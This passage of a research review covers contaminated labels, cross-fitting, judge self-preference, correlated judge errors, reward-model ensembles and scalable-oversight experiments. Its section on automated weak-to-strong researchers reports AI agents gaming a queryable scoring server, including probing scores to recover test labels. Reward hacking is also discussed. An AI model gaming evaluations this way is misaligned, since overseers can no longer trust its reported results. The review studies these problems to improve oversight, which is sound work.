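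Two folds take no more compute than ordinary training, but each grader learns from only half of the data, which may make it noticeably less accurate. Bai and colleagues split their data this way, although they used the second grader to check policies instead of labels. The result from Tanna and colleagues suggests trying three folds before ten. However, their teachers did not have to learn each task by adjusting their weights, so a reward model might lose more from a smaller training set. A team can check this by training one grader on two-thirds of the data and another on nine-tenths, then comparing them on a separate test set.

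Training a single teacher that doesn't memorize its data takes less compute. Dao and colleagues prove that training the teacher and student on the same data does little harm if the teacher's probabilities are accurate on those examples. Dong, Liu and Shang (2022), in *Toward Student-Oriented Teacher Network Training for Knowledge Distillation*, try to train such a teacher with two penalties. One limits how sharply the teacher's output can change when its input changes slightly. The other discourages the teacher from changing its predictions about the same image during training.

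On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes of images, the penalties raised one student's accuracy from 74.9% to 77.2%, even though its teacher's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 78.5%. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, the student improved by only 0.15 points. Dong and colleagues also discuss stopping the teacher's training early, but finding the best stopping point can take many trials because it depends on factors like the learning rate. Either method may produce good labels for a student, but both are less suitable for finding mistakes, because the teacher has still trained on the labels it would be checking.

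### Evidence from reward models

No published experiment appears to have compared out-of-fold with in-sample labels for LLM reward models with everything else held the same. Researchers have trained reward models on different parts of a dataset for other purposes. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) held out about 37% of the data from each reward model, but only for validation. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses disagreement among reward models, which may have been trained on different splits, to detect unfamiliar responses.

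This method may have helped win a contest to predict users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. The organization behind the site ran the contest, and Golubev, a contestant, describes the winning entry in *Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions*. The winner trained models with about 70 billion parameters in five folds, used their predictions to train five smaller models, and averaged the results. Golubev doesn't say whether each large model labeled only the fold it wasn't trained on.

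The closest comparison is in *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), which tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One used eight reward models trained on the dataset and removed the pairs in which they favored the recorded choice least. Another used six public reward models and removed a pair if most of them disagreed with its label. A third flipped the labels of those pairs instead of removing them. Yeh and Li then trained Llama 3 8B on each version of the data and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

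| Dataset | No cleaning | Removal by models trained on it | Removal by outside models | Flipping by outside models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.33 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removal by outside models gave the best score on all four datasets. The models that had trained on the data did worse, even though Yeh and Li tried four removal rates for them and reported the best result. GPT-4o also compared the policies' answers with those of a policy trained on the uncleaned data. In that comparison, the outside models' version did better on every dataset except UltraFeedback.

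This fits the case for cross-fitting but doesn't establish it. Yeh and Li chose the six outside models from the top of a public leaderboard, so those models may have been better graders. Some may also have been trained on these datasets, which are all public. The table does support the earlier arithmetic about flipping, since removing the disputed pairs beat flipping their labels every time.

Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models that chose training pairs for each other, a method also related to cross-fitting. With 40% of the labels corrupted, the two models averaged 68.2% accuracy across benchmarks, 5.4 points more than a standard reward model. But neither of the two was reliably out-of-fold, meaning it could have already trained on the pairs it chose.

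A fair test would need very little extra training. With five folds, each pair has one grader that didn't train on it and four that did. Researchers could label each pair twice, once with the grader that left it out and once with one of the other four. Both sets of labels would come from the same graders, trained on equal amounts of data, and would differ only in whether the grader had trained on the pair it labeled. The researchers could then train a new reward model on each set, use each model to train a policy, and have people compare the policies. If they also flipped some labels before training the graders, they could count how many of those errors each set corrects. Verhoeven and colleagues already had both kinds of predictions from their 25 reward models.

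### Exposure from pretraining

Cross-fitting controls only the training the team does itself. The K graders normally start from copies of the same pretrained model, so if that model has memorized a pair's label, leaving the pair out of fine-tuning doesn't remove the label from any of them.

Suppose the shared model had memorized 30% of the correct published labels and 30% of the wrong ones during pretraining, and retained them through fine-tuning. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the out-of-fold graders would then dispute 245 labels instead of 350 and find 140 mistakes instead of 200, which would make the dataset look cleaner than it is. Comparing the graders with one another wouldn't expose the problem, because all of them would agree with the memorized labels.

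The five CafeBERT teachers in *GoiBERT* have this limitation. The team removed passages that overlapped with the test data from the text it gathered itself, but CafeBERT had already been pretrained. Tabular models sometimes avoid the problem. The original TabPFN, an early model of the kind that Tanna and colleagues use, was trained only on synthetic tables, so it can't have memorized a real dataset's labels before a team applies it.

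Removing a language model's pretraining exposure to the examples would take K separate pretraining runs, each leaving out one fold, which would cost far more than collecting new labels. Cross-fitting also doesn't prevent self-preference or preference leakage. If the pretrained model wrote some of the responses, or was used to train the model that did, all K graders built from it have that connection to the responses, whichever labels are left out of their training.

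## Independent judges, fresh test items and human checks

To deal with exposure that cross-fitting does not remove, a team has to use something from outside, such as an unrelated judge, new test items or a sample of human labels.

### Judges from other families

A judge from another developer can't favor its own writing, because it wrote none of the answers. It also avoids preference leakage if none of the competing models were trained on its output. The extra cost is usually small, since the team only has to rent a different model. But the new judge may still have been trained on published test labels, which any developer could have collected.

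The benefit depends on how strongly judges favor their own families. Awuni and colleagues measured this with a crossed panel, in which every judge grades every competitor, using four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

Awuni and colleagues measured bias by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have mixed bias with quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families' and Yi's were the weakest. That method would give Qwen a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi almost none. The table shows the share of comparisons that each family won, with ties counting as half.

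| Family that wrote the answers | Its own family's judge | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 | 54% | 46% |
| Yi 1.5 | 50% | 42% |

Yi's judge looks impartial, because it supported Yi's answers half the time. The other judges supported the same answers only 42% of the time.

The algebra behind this is short. Judge j's support for family c is:

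support = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

Here b_c is the relative quality of the family's answers, and γ_jc is any extra support from this particular judge. The b values sum to zero, and so do the γ values for each judge and for each family. If Qwen's judge gives Qwen an extra γ, it gives the other three families −γ/3 on average, and the other three judges give Qwen −γ/3 on average. Comparing Qwen with the other families under Qwen's judge yields (4/3)(b + γ), while comparing Qwen's judge with the other judges on Qwen's answers yields only (4/3)γ, because quality cancels.

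The average advantage was 6.7 points, and using blind human verdicts to control for quality did not shrink it. The real preference may be larger, because the researchers counted a tie whenever a judge named a different winner after the two answers swapped places, which happened in 55.4% of pairs. Independent random mistakes would reverse a verdict at most half the time, so at least some judges were partly following the order of the answers. All four families are fairly old, and current judges may be more or less biased.

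A panel with one judge from each competing family cancels only part of the bias, because judges can favor their own families by different amounts. Gemma's judge added about 8 points for its family, while Llama's added only about 3. Using judges from neither competitor's family is cleaner. When one judge shared a family with one competitor, the result differed from the balanced panel's in 18.5% of comparisons.

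An evaluator can choose an unrelated judge only if developers disclose where their training data came from, as the Olmo 3 team did. Anyone who publishes scores should also name the exact version of every grader and say whether it supplied rewards during training. Awuni and colleagues recommend reporting how the results change when the panel changes, which gives readers some idea of how much the choice of judge mattered.

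### Judging one quality at a time

Teams that can't switch judges, perhaps because only one model is good enough at the task, can try changing the prompt instead. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the judge pick the better of two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer picked on most of the five criteria wins. This should make a familiar style less likely to sway the overall verdict.

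The test used pairs of answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a 0-to-10 scale. Among four models with a strong bias, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. It fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the other three must have improved much less on average. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

The method needs no retraining, but the judge has more to decide for each pair, and the evidence comes from only 100 prompts. A team should also measure a judge's bias before trying to correct it, because in the same study Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other models chose their own answers less often than the baseline predicted.

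### Different developers, similar mistakes

An unrelated judge may still share mistakes with the model it grades. If both have learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the judge will mark that answer correct, whatever its style.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of such overlap:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

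Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is 0.42. The full version of the measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

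Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing a reference solution. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama had scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. The pattern also held across model families, though this example could reflect a judge's preference for its own family.

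Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Shared training data and distillation are plausible causes, but neither study establishes them.

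Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

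effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

The nine judges provide 2.2 effective votes, and an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would provide only 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective votes to 1.9. The sentences come from public datasets, so some judges may have memorized the same original labels, which may differ from the new majority.

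Later studies found the same problem in other settings. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and that the correlation was higher among the most accurate judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, a significant difference between two systems disappeared once they accounted for shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the text-labeling model Jev with ordinary LLM judges, which repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

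### Averaging and worst-case scoring

During training, a team can combine several reward models into an ensemble. This helps most with errors that differ between the models, such as noise that only one of them memorized. However, the team has to train every model and run all of them on every response.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine scores. Suppose five graders give response X scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8, and all five give response Y 3.5. Averaging favors X, 4 to 3.5, because of the single 8. Worst-case scoring uses the lowest score and favors Y, 3.5 to 3. The third method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, X drops to 2 and Y stays at 3.5.

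The five reward models were trained on the same data, with a quarter of the labels flipped, and differed only in their random seeds. A larger reward model provided the true scores. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, averaging the five models' scores eventually led to overoptimization, but the two cautious methods did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

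Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with real human preferences. They pretrained five copies of a model from scratch, then fine-tuned each copy several times as a reward model. On a summarization task, answers selected by a single reward model beat the starting policy's answers 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of reward models from one pretrained copy reached 87.3%, and one that drew on all five copies reached 90%. With large models, repeating pretraining would be far too expensive for most teams.

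Even the more varied ensemble rewarded some bad habits. After reinforcement learning, about half of a chat assistant's answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. The human labels favored such features at most slightly, but all the graders exaggerated that preference.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic behind this limit. If J graders each have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, then:

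variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If each grader has a typical error of 1 (σ = 1), averaging five independent graders reduces the error to 0.45. If the graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), the error falls only to 0.77, and adding more graders cannot bring it below 0.71. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result for training, where the policy converges to the one that best suits the graders' shared bias as the ensemble grows.

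Disagreement among the graders doesn't reveal an error they all share. If every grader overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't separate the two cases, so finding a shared error requires outside evidence of quality.

In one test, five graders chose among 32 answers to each math problem. Together they picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single graders did on average. No other way of combining their scores, including worst-case scoring, clearly beat a plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, which left little room to detect a difference.

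### Fresh test items

New test items guard against the judge having memorized the questions, answers or labels. A team can write the items after the judge's training cutoff or keep them private. Neither approach prevents self-preference or preference leakage, because a judge can favor answers in a familiar style even when the question wasn't in its training data.

The labels need to be independent too. RewardBench 2 has fresh prompts, but Kohli chose the original RewardBench because models had supplied some of the newer benchmark's labels. Agreement between GPT-4o and Claude, for example, determined labels in the factuality category. A judge from either family might match those labels because it makes the same mistakes.

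Published test items become less useful once developers gather new training data, which may include them. The prompts in RewardBench 2 have been public since 2025, so a judge trained on text from 2026 may have memorized them. Private items stay useful longer, but sending them to a commercial judge gives its provider a copy, and the contract determines whether the provider may train on it.

Private items also become less reliable with repeated use, even if no model trains on them. Suppose a team tests 20 judges on 500 private items, and every judge's true accuracy is 75%. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.9 points. If the judges' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 78.6% on average, by luck alone. Testing the chosen judge once on a second private set would remove this inflation, but the team would have to pay for twice as many labels.

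### Correcting an average with human labels

Human labels can correct a judge's average whatever kind of exposure distorted it. The method, called prediction-powered inference, uses the judge on many items and people on a small random sample:

corrected average = judge's average on all items + average of (human − judge) on the sample

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased and gives its variance when the sample is separate from the main set. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a chatbot's 10,000 answers. People and the judge both grade another 400 answers, chosen at random from the same source. The judge passes 48 that people fail, and fails 16 that people pass. The average difference is (16 − 48)/400, or −8 points, so the corrected pass rate is 72%.

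The standard error has two parts:

- The judge's average contributes a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000 = 0.000016.
- The differences contribute (0.16 − 0.08²) / 400 = 0.000384, where 0.16 is the share of answers on which the judge and people disagree.

The sum is 0.0004, so the standard error is 2.0 points, and a 95% interval runs from about 68% to 76%. The uncorrected judge has a standard error of only 0.4 points, but its average is 8 points too high. The 400 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.2 points, so adding the judge's grades reduced the error about as much as 100 extra human labels would have. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that each extra item graded by the judge reduces the variance without adding bias. In this example, more judge-graded items would reduce it only slightly, because the human sample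 accounts for 96% of the variance.

A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge disagreed with people on 30% of the answers instead of 16%, with the same average difference, the standard error would be 2.7 points, and the team would do better to ignore the judge. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to multiply the judge's grades by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. In the original example, a weight of about 0.6 lowers the standard error to 1.8 points. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies similar weights to model rankings, where a weight near zero means an unhelpful judge has little effect.

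The savings are often modest. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' scores and found that the judges added only a little precision. Recalibrating the scores with cross-fitting brought no consistent further gain. Kohli also cites a 2025 proof by Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

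Human labels are more expensive than AI scores. Yang and colleagues estimate that having three people score each of 2,000 responses would cost $5,000 to $7,500, while two AI judges scored them for $78.

The correction also applies only to the average. It doesn't show which of the judge's grades are wrong, so it can't be used to fix individual training labels. Subtracting 8 points from every grade would change nothing in GRPO, which already subtracts the group's average. A team comparing two chatbots needs a human sample for each one. If the judge overrates one chatbot by 10 points and the other by 2, a single pooled correction leaves the first with an unfair 8-point advantage.

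The judge must not have trained on the human labels in the sample. If it had memorized half of the 400 labels and made its usual mistakes on the rest, the average difference would shrink from −8 points to −4, and the corrected pass rate would be 76% instead of 72%. The standard error would also fall, from 2.0 points to 1.5, so the worse estimate would look more precise. Evaluators can avoid this by collecting new labels and keeping them private until the evaluation is over.

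## Supervising models more capable than their graders

Researchers usually find a biased grader by comparing its grades with answers known to be right. Pombal and colleagues had real test results, so they could count the failures that GPT-5 wrongly passed, and most of the other studies used human labels in the same way. Scalable oversight concerns tasks where people can't easily supply these answers, such as deciding whether a million lines of code are safe to run.

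If a grader approves 90% of such programs, the programs may be safe, or the grader may favor the style of the model that wrote them. A sample of human labels would normally show which explanation is right, but here people would miss many of the flaws too. Adding more AI judges would help only somewhat, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

Researchers therefore test oversight methods on tasks whose answers they know. Those answers are often public, so the models in the test may have trained on them. A method can then succeed because the models remember the answers, which won't help on tasks nobody can check.

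### Sandwiching

Sandwiching, a test Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, uses a model that is better at a task than ordinary people but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without any help from the experts or their writing, and the experts then judge the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a model give only sound medical advice, and doctors would check how well they did. Like people supervising a model more capable than any human, the non-experts can't verify the model's claims, but in this test experts can find their mistakes.

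*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified version run at Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant. The questions came from MMLU and from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. The QuALITY stories are about 5,000 words long, and participants had only five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the assistant to find the relevant passages.

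| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher than either did alone. The samples were small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per task. The researchers excluded a fifth participant from each group for scoring too well without help. They also used published answer keys instead of experts and told participants the right answer after each question, which real overseers would not learn.

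A model that had memorized the answer key would spoil this test. Suppose an oversight method gets people to 60% on new questions. If the model has memorized 40% of the answers and people accept those, they will score 76% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6), and the method will look much better than it is. The model's own score may not reveal the problem, because a model that knew 40% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest would score only 55%.

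Sandwiching needs a model that knows things the participants don't, so knowledge from pretraining is not itself a flaw in the experiment. The test is fair if the model has learned medicine from textbooks, but not if it has learned the answers to a particular medical exam. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that multiple-choice questions like theirs are common on the web, so the model had to some extent trained on the task. Simple recall would help the model alone as much as it helps the team, so it can't easily explain the team's extra ten points. But careful questioning might bring out memorized answers that a single prompt misses.

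The participants also became too confident. On 84 of the MMLU questions, their combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Without an answer key, the wrong answers would have looked the same as the right ones.

### A weak model as the teacher

Sandwiching is slow because it needs human participants. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI replaced the people with a small, weak model. It labeled training data for a much stronger model, as people might one day do for models more capable than themselves. The experiments tested whether the strong model would do better than the weak one or copy its mistakes.

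For 22 language datasets, they used this procedure:

1. Split the labeled examples in half.
2. Train the weak model on the true labels of the first half.
3. Have the weak model label the second half.
4. Train the strong model on those weak labels.
5. Train another copy of the strong model on true labels, as a ceiling.

The split keeps the true labels from reaching the strong model through the weak model. Suppose the weak model is right on 65% of new examples but 95% of the ones it trained on. If it labeled its own training data, the strong model would train on labels that were 95% right, and we would learn little about weak supervision from its success. The design is one half of two-fold cross-fitting, since only the second half of the data gets out-of-fold labels.

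Burns and colleagues also kept all examples made from each multiple-choice question in the same half, so the weak model couldn't infer a withheld label from a related one.

They summarized each result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it matches the ceiling.

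Strong students nearly always beat their teachers. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR was about 0.25. Adding a confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for making confident predictions even when they contradict the teacher's labels, raised it to nearly 0.8. For reward models trained on ChatGPT's preference data, PGR was usually only about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

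### What the strong model already knew

Burns and colleagues warn that these results may be too optimistic because of what they call pretraining leakage. The strong models' pretraining data included human solutions to many of the tasks. It very likely contained, in some form, simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of the datasets. Nobody has written down the answers to problems beyond human ability, so a future model's knowledge of them may be harder to bring out with weak labels.

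Leakage can greatly inflate PGR. Suppose that on new questions the teacher scores 60%, the student 66% and the ceiling 90%, for a PGR of 0.2. Now suppose the strong model has memorized the answers to half the test questions and always gets those right. The student's score rises to 83% and the ceiling's to 95%. The PGR is then 23/35, or 0.66, although the weak labels are no more useful than before.

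The team also trained models to find the best move in chess puzzles, and the pretraining data had included games between fairly strong players. Some students with very weak teachers did worse than a model of the same size with no puzzle training. These students might still have beaten their teachers, so a positive PGR doesn't prove that the weak labels helped.

The confidence loss might also benefit from leakage, since it lets a student keep its own predictions, including answers it has memorized. No experiment has separated this effect from better use of the student's skills. The research group EleutherAI later tried several ways to improve weak-to-strong training, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

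One experiment on images avoided leaked labels. The strong student models had learned from pictures without labels, using a method called DINO, and their teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students did much better than AlexNet. A student can therefore beat its teacher without leaked labels, but leaked labels could still account for much of the gain on the language tasks.

For the reward models, PGR rose by about 0.1 to 0.2 when the researchers first trained the strong model on the text of the ChatGPT comparisons, without the human choices. The ceiling model had the same extra training, so more data alone does not explain the gain. The researchers note that people or stronger models wrote some of those responses, which may have passed on a little of the same kind of human guidance as pretraining does.

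Future models will also have trained on so much human writing that they may be very good at predicting what a human labeler would say, mistakes included. A model trained on human labels could then learn to imitate the labeler instead of giving its best answer. The strong models in these experiments had no such preparation for imitating a small model, which is another reason the results may be optimistic.

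The student models did learn some of their teachers' errors. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment required the true labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that a strong model should not train too long on weak labels.

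### Automated researchers and the test they could query

In 2026, Anthropic gave the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that proposed methods, trained models and shared their findings. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Both models' main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. They trained on separate data from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public preference datasets. The test included held-out examples from those datasets and examples from RewardBench 2 and a similar benchmark.

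Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000.

The 0.97 probably overstates how well the method works on new data. The agents had no access to the test labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server an unlimited number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. In one case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next one.

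Scores can also reveal labels directly. If an agent changes its answer to one question and the score rises, the new answer is right. Agents used this method to recover the labels of the five test examples they were least sure about. Limiting submissions stopped such behavior only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of research. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the test.

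In a fairer test, the researchers applied two of the methods to math and coding tasks that the agents had not used to develop them. They allowed changes to settings such as the learning rate, but not to the methods themselves.

| Method | Chat | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | Not given | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The second method relied heavily on what the strong student could predict without training, and those predictions were much weaker on coding. The researchers then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 using real production data. It raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. They suspect the gain was small because they used a simple way of reading the model's preferences.

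Pretraining exposure is harder to rule out. Wen and colleagues say they chose datasets that a model couldn't solve just by memorizing pretraining data, and most of their baselines reached a PGR of only about 0.2. But one of the math tests used problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Wu and colleagues had found that an earlier Qwen math model could complete 20% of the 2024 problems from memory, so the math result deserves more caution than the others.

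Two of the agents' methods used a form of cross-fitting. One, which reached a PGR of 0.75, favored examples whose weak labels could be predicted by out-of-fold classifiers. The other, which reached 0.62, replaced the weak labels with out-of-fold labels from two copies of the strong model. Both methods included other steps, so their scores don't show how much the out-of-fold predictions helped.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, protected its tests better. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery. They submitted trained models instead of predictions and never received the test examples. One benchmark for each behavior was hidden from them entirely, and the operating system blocked access to it. For all ten behaviors, the model trained with the highest-scoring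 method did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When agents optimized for one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalize. But benchmarks can already measure success on these behaviors, so the problem is easier than supervising work that nobody can check.

### Labels without a labeler

If weak labels mislead a strong model, one option is to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label data with no human answers at all. Their method searches for a set of labels that fit together. It gives any proposed set this score, which they call mutual predictability:

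score = Σ log P(label_i | item_i, all the other items and their labels)

To calculate one term of the score, the method puts every other labeled example in the prompt and checks how much probability the model gives to the remaining example's label. If the model gives a claim a 90% chance of being "true", labeling it "true" adds −0.11 to the score and labeling it "false" adds −2.30. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, usually keeping changes that raise the score. A second rule excludes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same math problem as correct. Without this rule, giving every example the same label can score well.

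Leaving each label out of its own prompt resembles cross-fitting with one example per fold, and neither method removes labels that the model memorized in pretraining from its weights. If the model memorized a benchmark's labels, the search would tend to settle on the published labels, including the wrong ones, and its accuracy measured against them would be nearly perfect.

The method did as well as training on the benchmark's own labels for TruthfulQA and for checking solutions to GSM8K math problems. On Alpaca, a set of paired chat responses, it beat training on labels from individual crowdworkers. The researchers found the results "suspiciously close to training with actual labels", so they repeated the experiment on different datasets, ran the method on a file with the labels removed, and had a coauthor reproduce the findings with separate code and another model. These checks make it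 unlikely that the program read the labels by mistake, but they don't test whether the models had memorized labels during pretraining from the three datasets, which are all public.

Other results offer some evidence against memorization. The same pretrained models often did no better than guessing when asked directly, with no examples, so they could not simply recite the labels. Examples in the prompt might still help a model retrieve memorized labels. The math solutions were also new, because language models wrote them for the study, though a model that had memorized GSM8K's final answers would find those solutions easier to check.

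The most convincing result comes from an experiment on about 400,000 comparisons from the private data used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku. The human labels were never public, so they are much less likely to have been in the pretraining data. The method labeled 6,000 of the comparisons. A reward model trained on these then labeled the rest, and a final reward model was trained on the full set. This final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on the human labels. A policy trained with it also won 60% of head-to-head comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised reward model, although the judge was a third reward model, used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

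On another task, predicting a blogger's gender, the method was right 80% of the time and people were right 60% of the time. The researchers present this as a superhuman ability. But the blog posts come from a public collection that includes the bloggers' descriptions of themselves, so some of the models may have trained on the answers.

The method can find only what is already salient to the model. When the researchers secretly preferred whichever of two poems mentioned the sun, it did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) notes that the search uses no labels, but the full process is semi-supervised because it includes pretraining.

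A model may also settle on the wrong idea and apply it consistently. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods, including one related to the method above that needs less compute. In one test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually accurate, but most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Other tests used training examples that nearly all had the same correct label, or included questions with no right answer. No method did reliably well on any of the three problems. The researchers could identify these failures because they had kept the true labels for testing.

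### Graders that experts keep correcting

Sometimes experts can judge a model's work but have time for only a small part of it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used a cheap grader, based on the same model as the policy, for most of the training and periodically corrected it with expert feedback. In their two experiments, stronger models stood in for the human experts. Claude Opus 4.1 gave feedback on Qwen3-8B's short stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave feedback on Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for AI safety experiments.

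In the best version, the grader first trained on the expert's written critiques of the untrained policy's work. Then, every few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, the expert critiqued a fresh batch of the current policy's work, and the grader trained on those critiques too. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each approach achieved, where 100% means matching a policy trained directly on the expert's scores.

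| How the cheap grader learned from the expert | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| Instructions or examples in its prompt | Up to 35% | Up to 35% |
| Repeated fine-tuning on critiques | About 80% to 100% | 100% |

For stories, getting the full improvement took a third as many expert judgments as direct training did, and getting 80% of it took as little as a twentieth as many. Experiment plans took about a tenth as many.

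The story grader needed fresh examples as the policy changed. Ye and Benton saved the grader after each round of corrections and used each version to train a new policy from the start. All the versions agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained policy's stories, but only the second and third produced the full improvement. The first version had trained only on the untrained policy's stories, and it became less reliable as the new policy's writing moved away from them. Testing it on the original stories would not have revealed this. Written critiques also mattered, because a grader that learned only the expert's numerical scores led to overoptimization within 200 steps of each update.

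The policy and the grader were trained on the same prompts, so the grader had already learned from critiques of other responses to them. The final evaluation used separate prompts, which limits how much this familiarity could inflate the results. A bigger limitation is that the expert, Opus, both taught the grader and measured the policy's success. If Opus overrates some kind of story, a policy that learns to write it will appear to have improved. Even training directly on Opus's scores eventually made the outputs too similar, and the researchers had to stop it early by hand.

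### Lie detectors trained on different data

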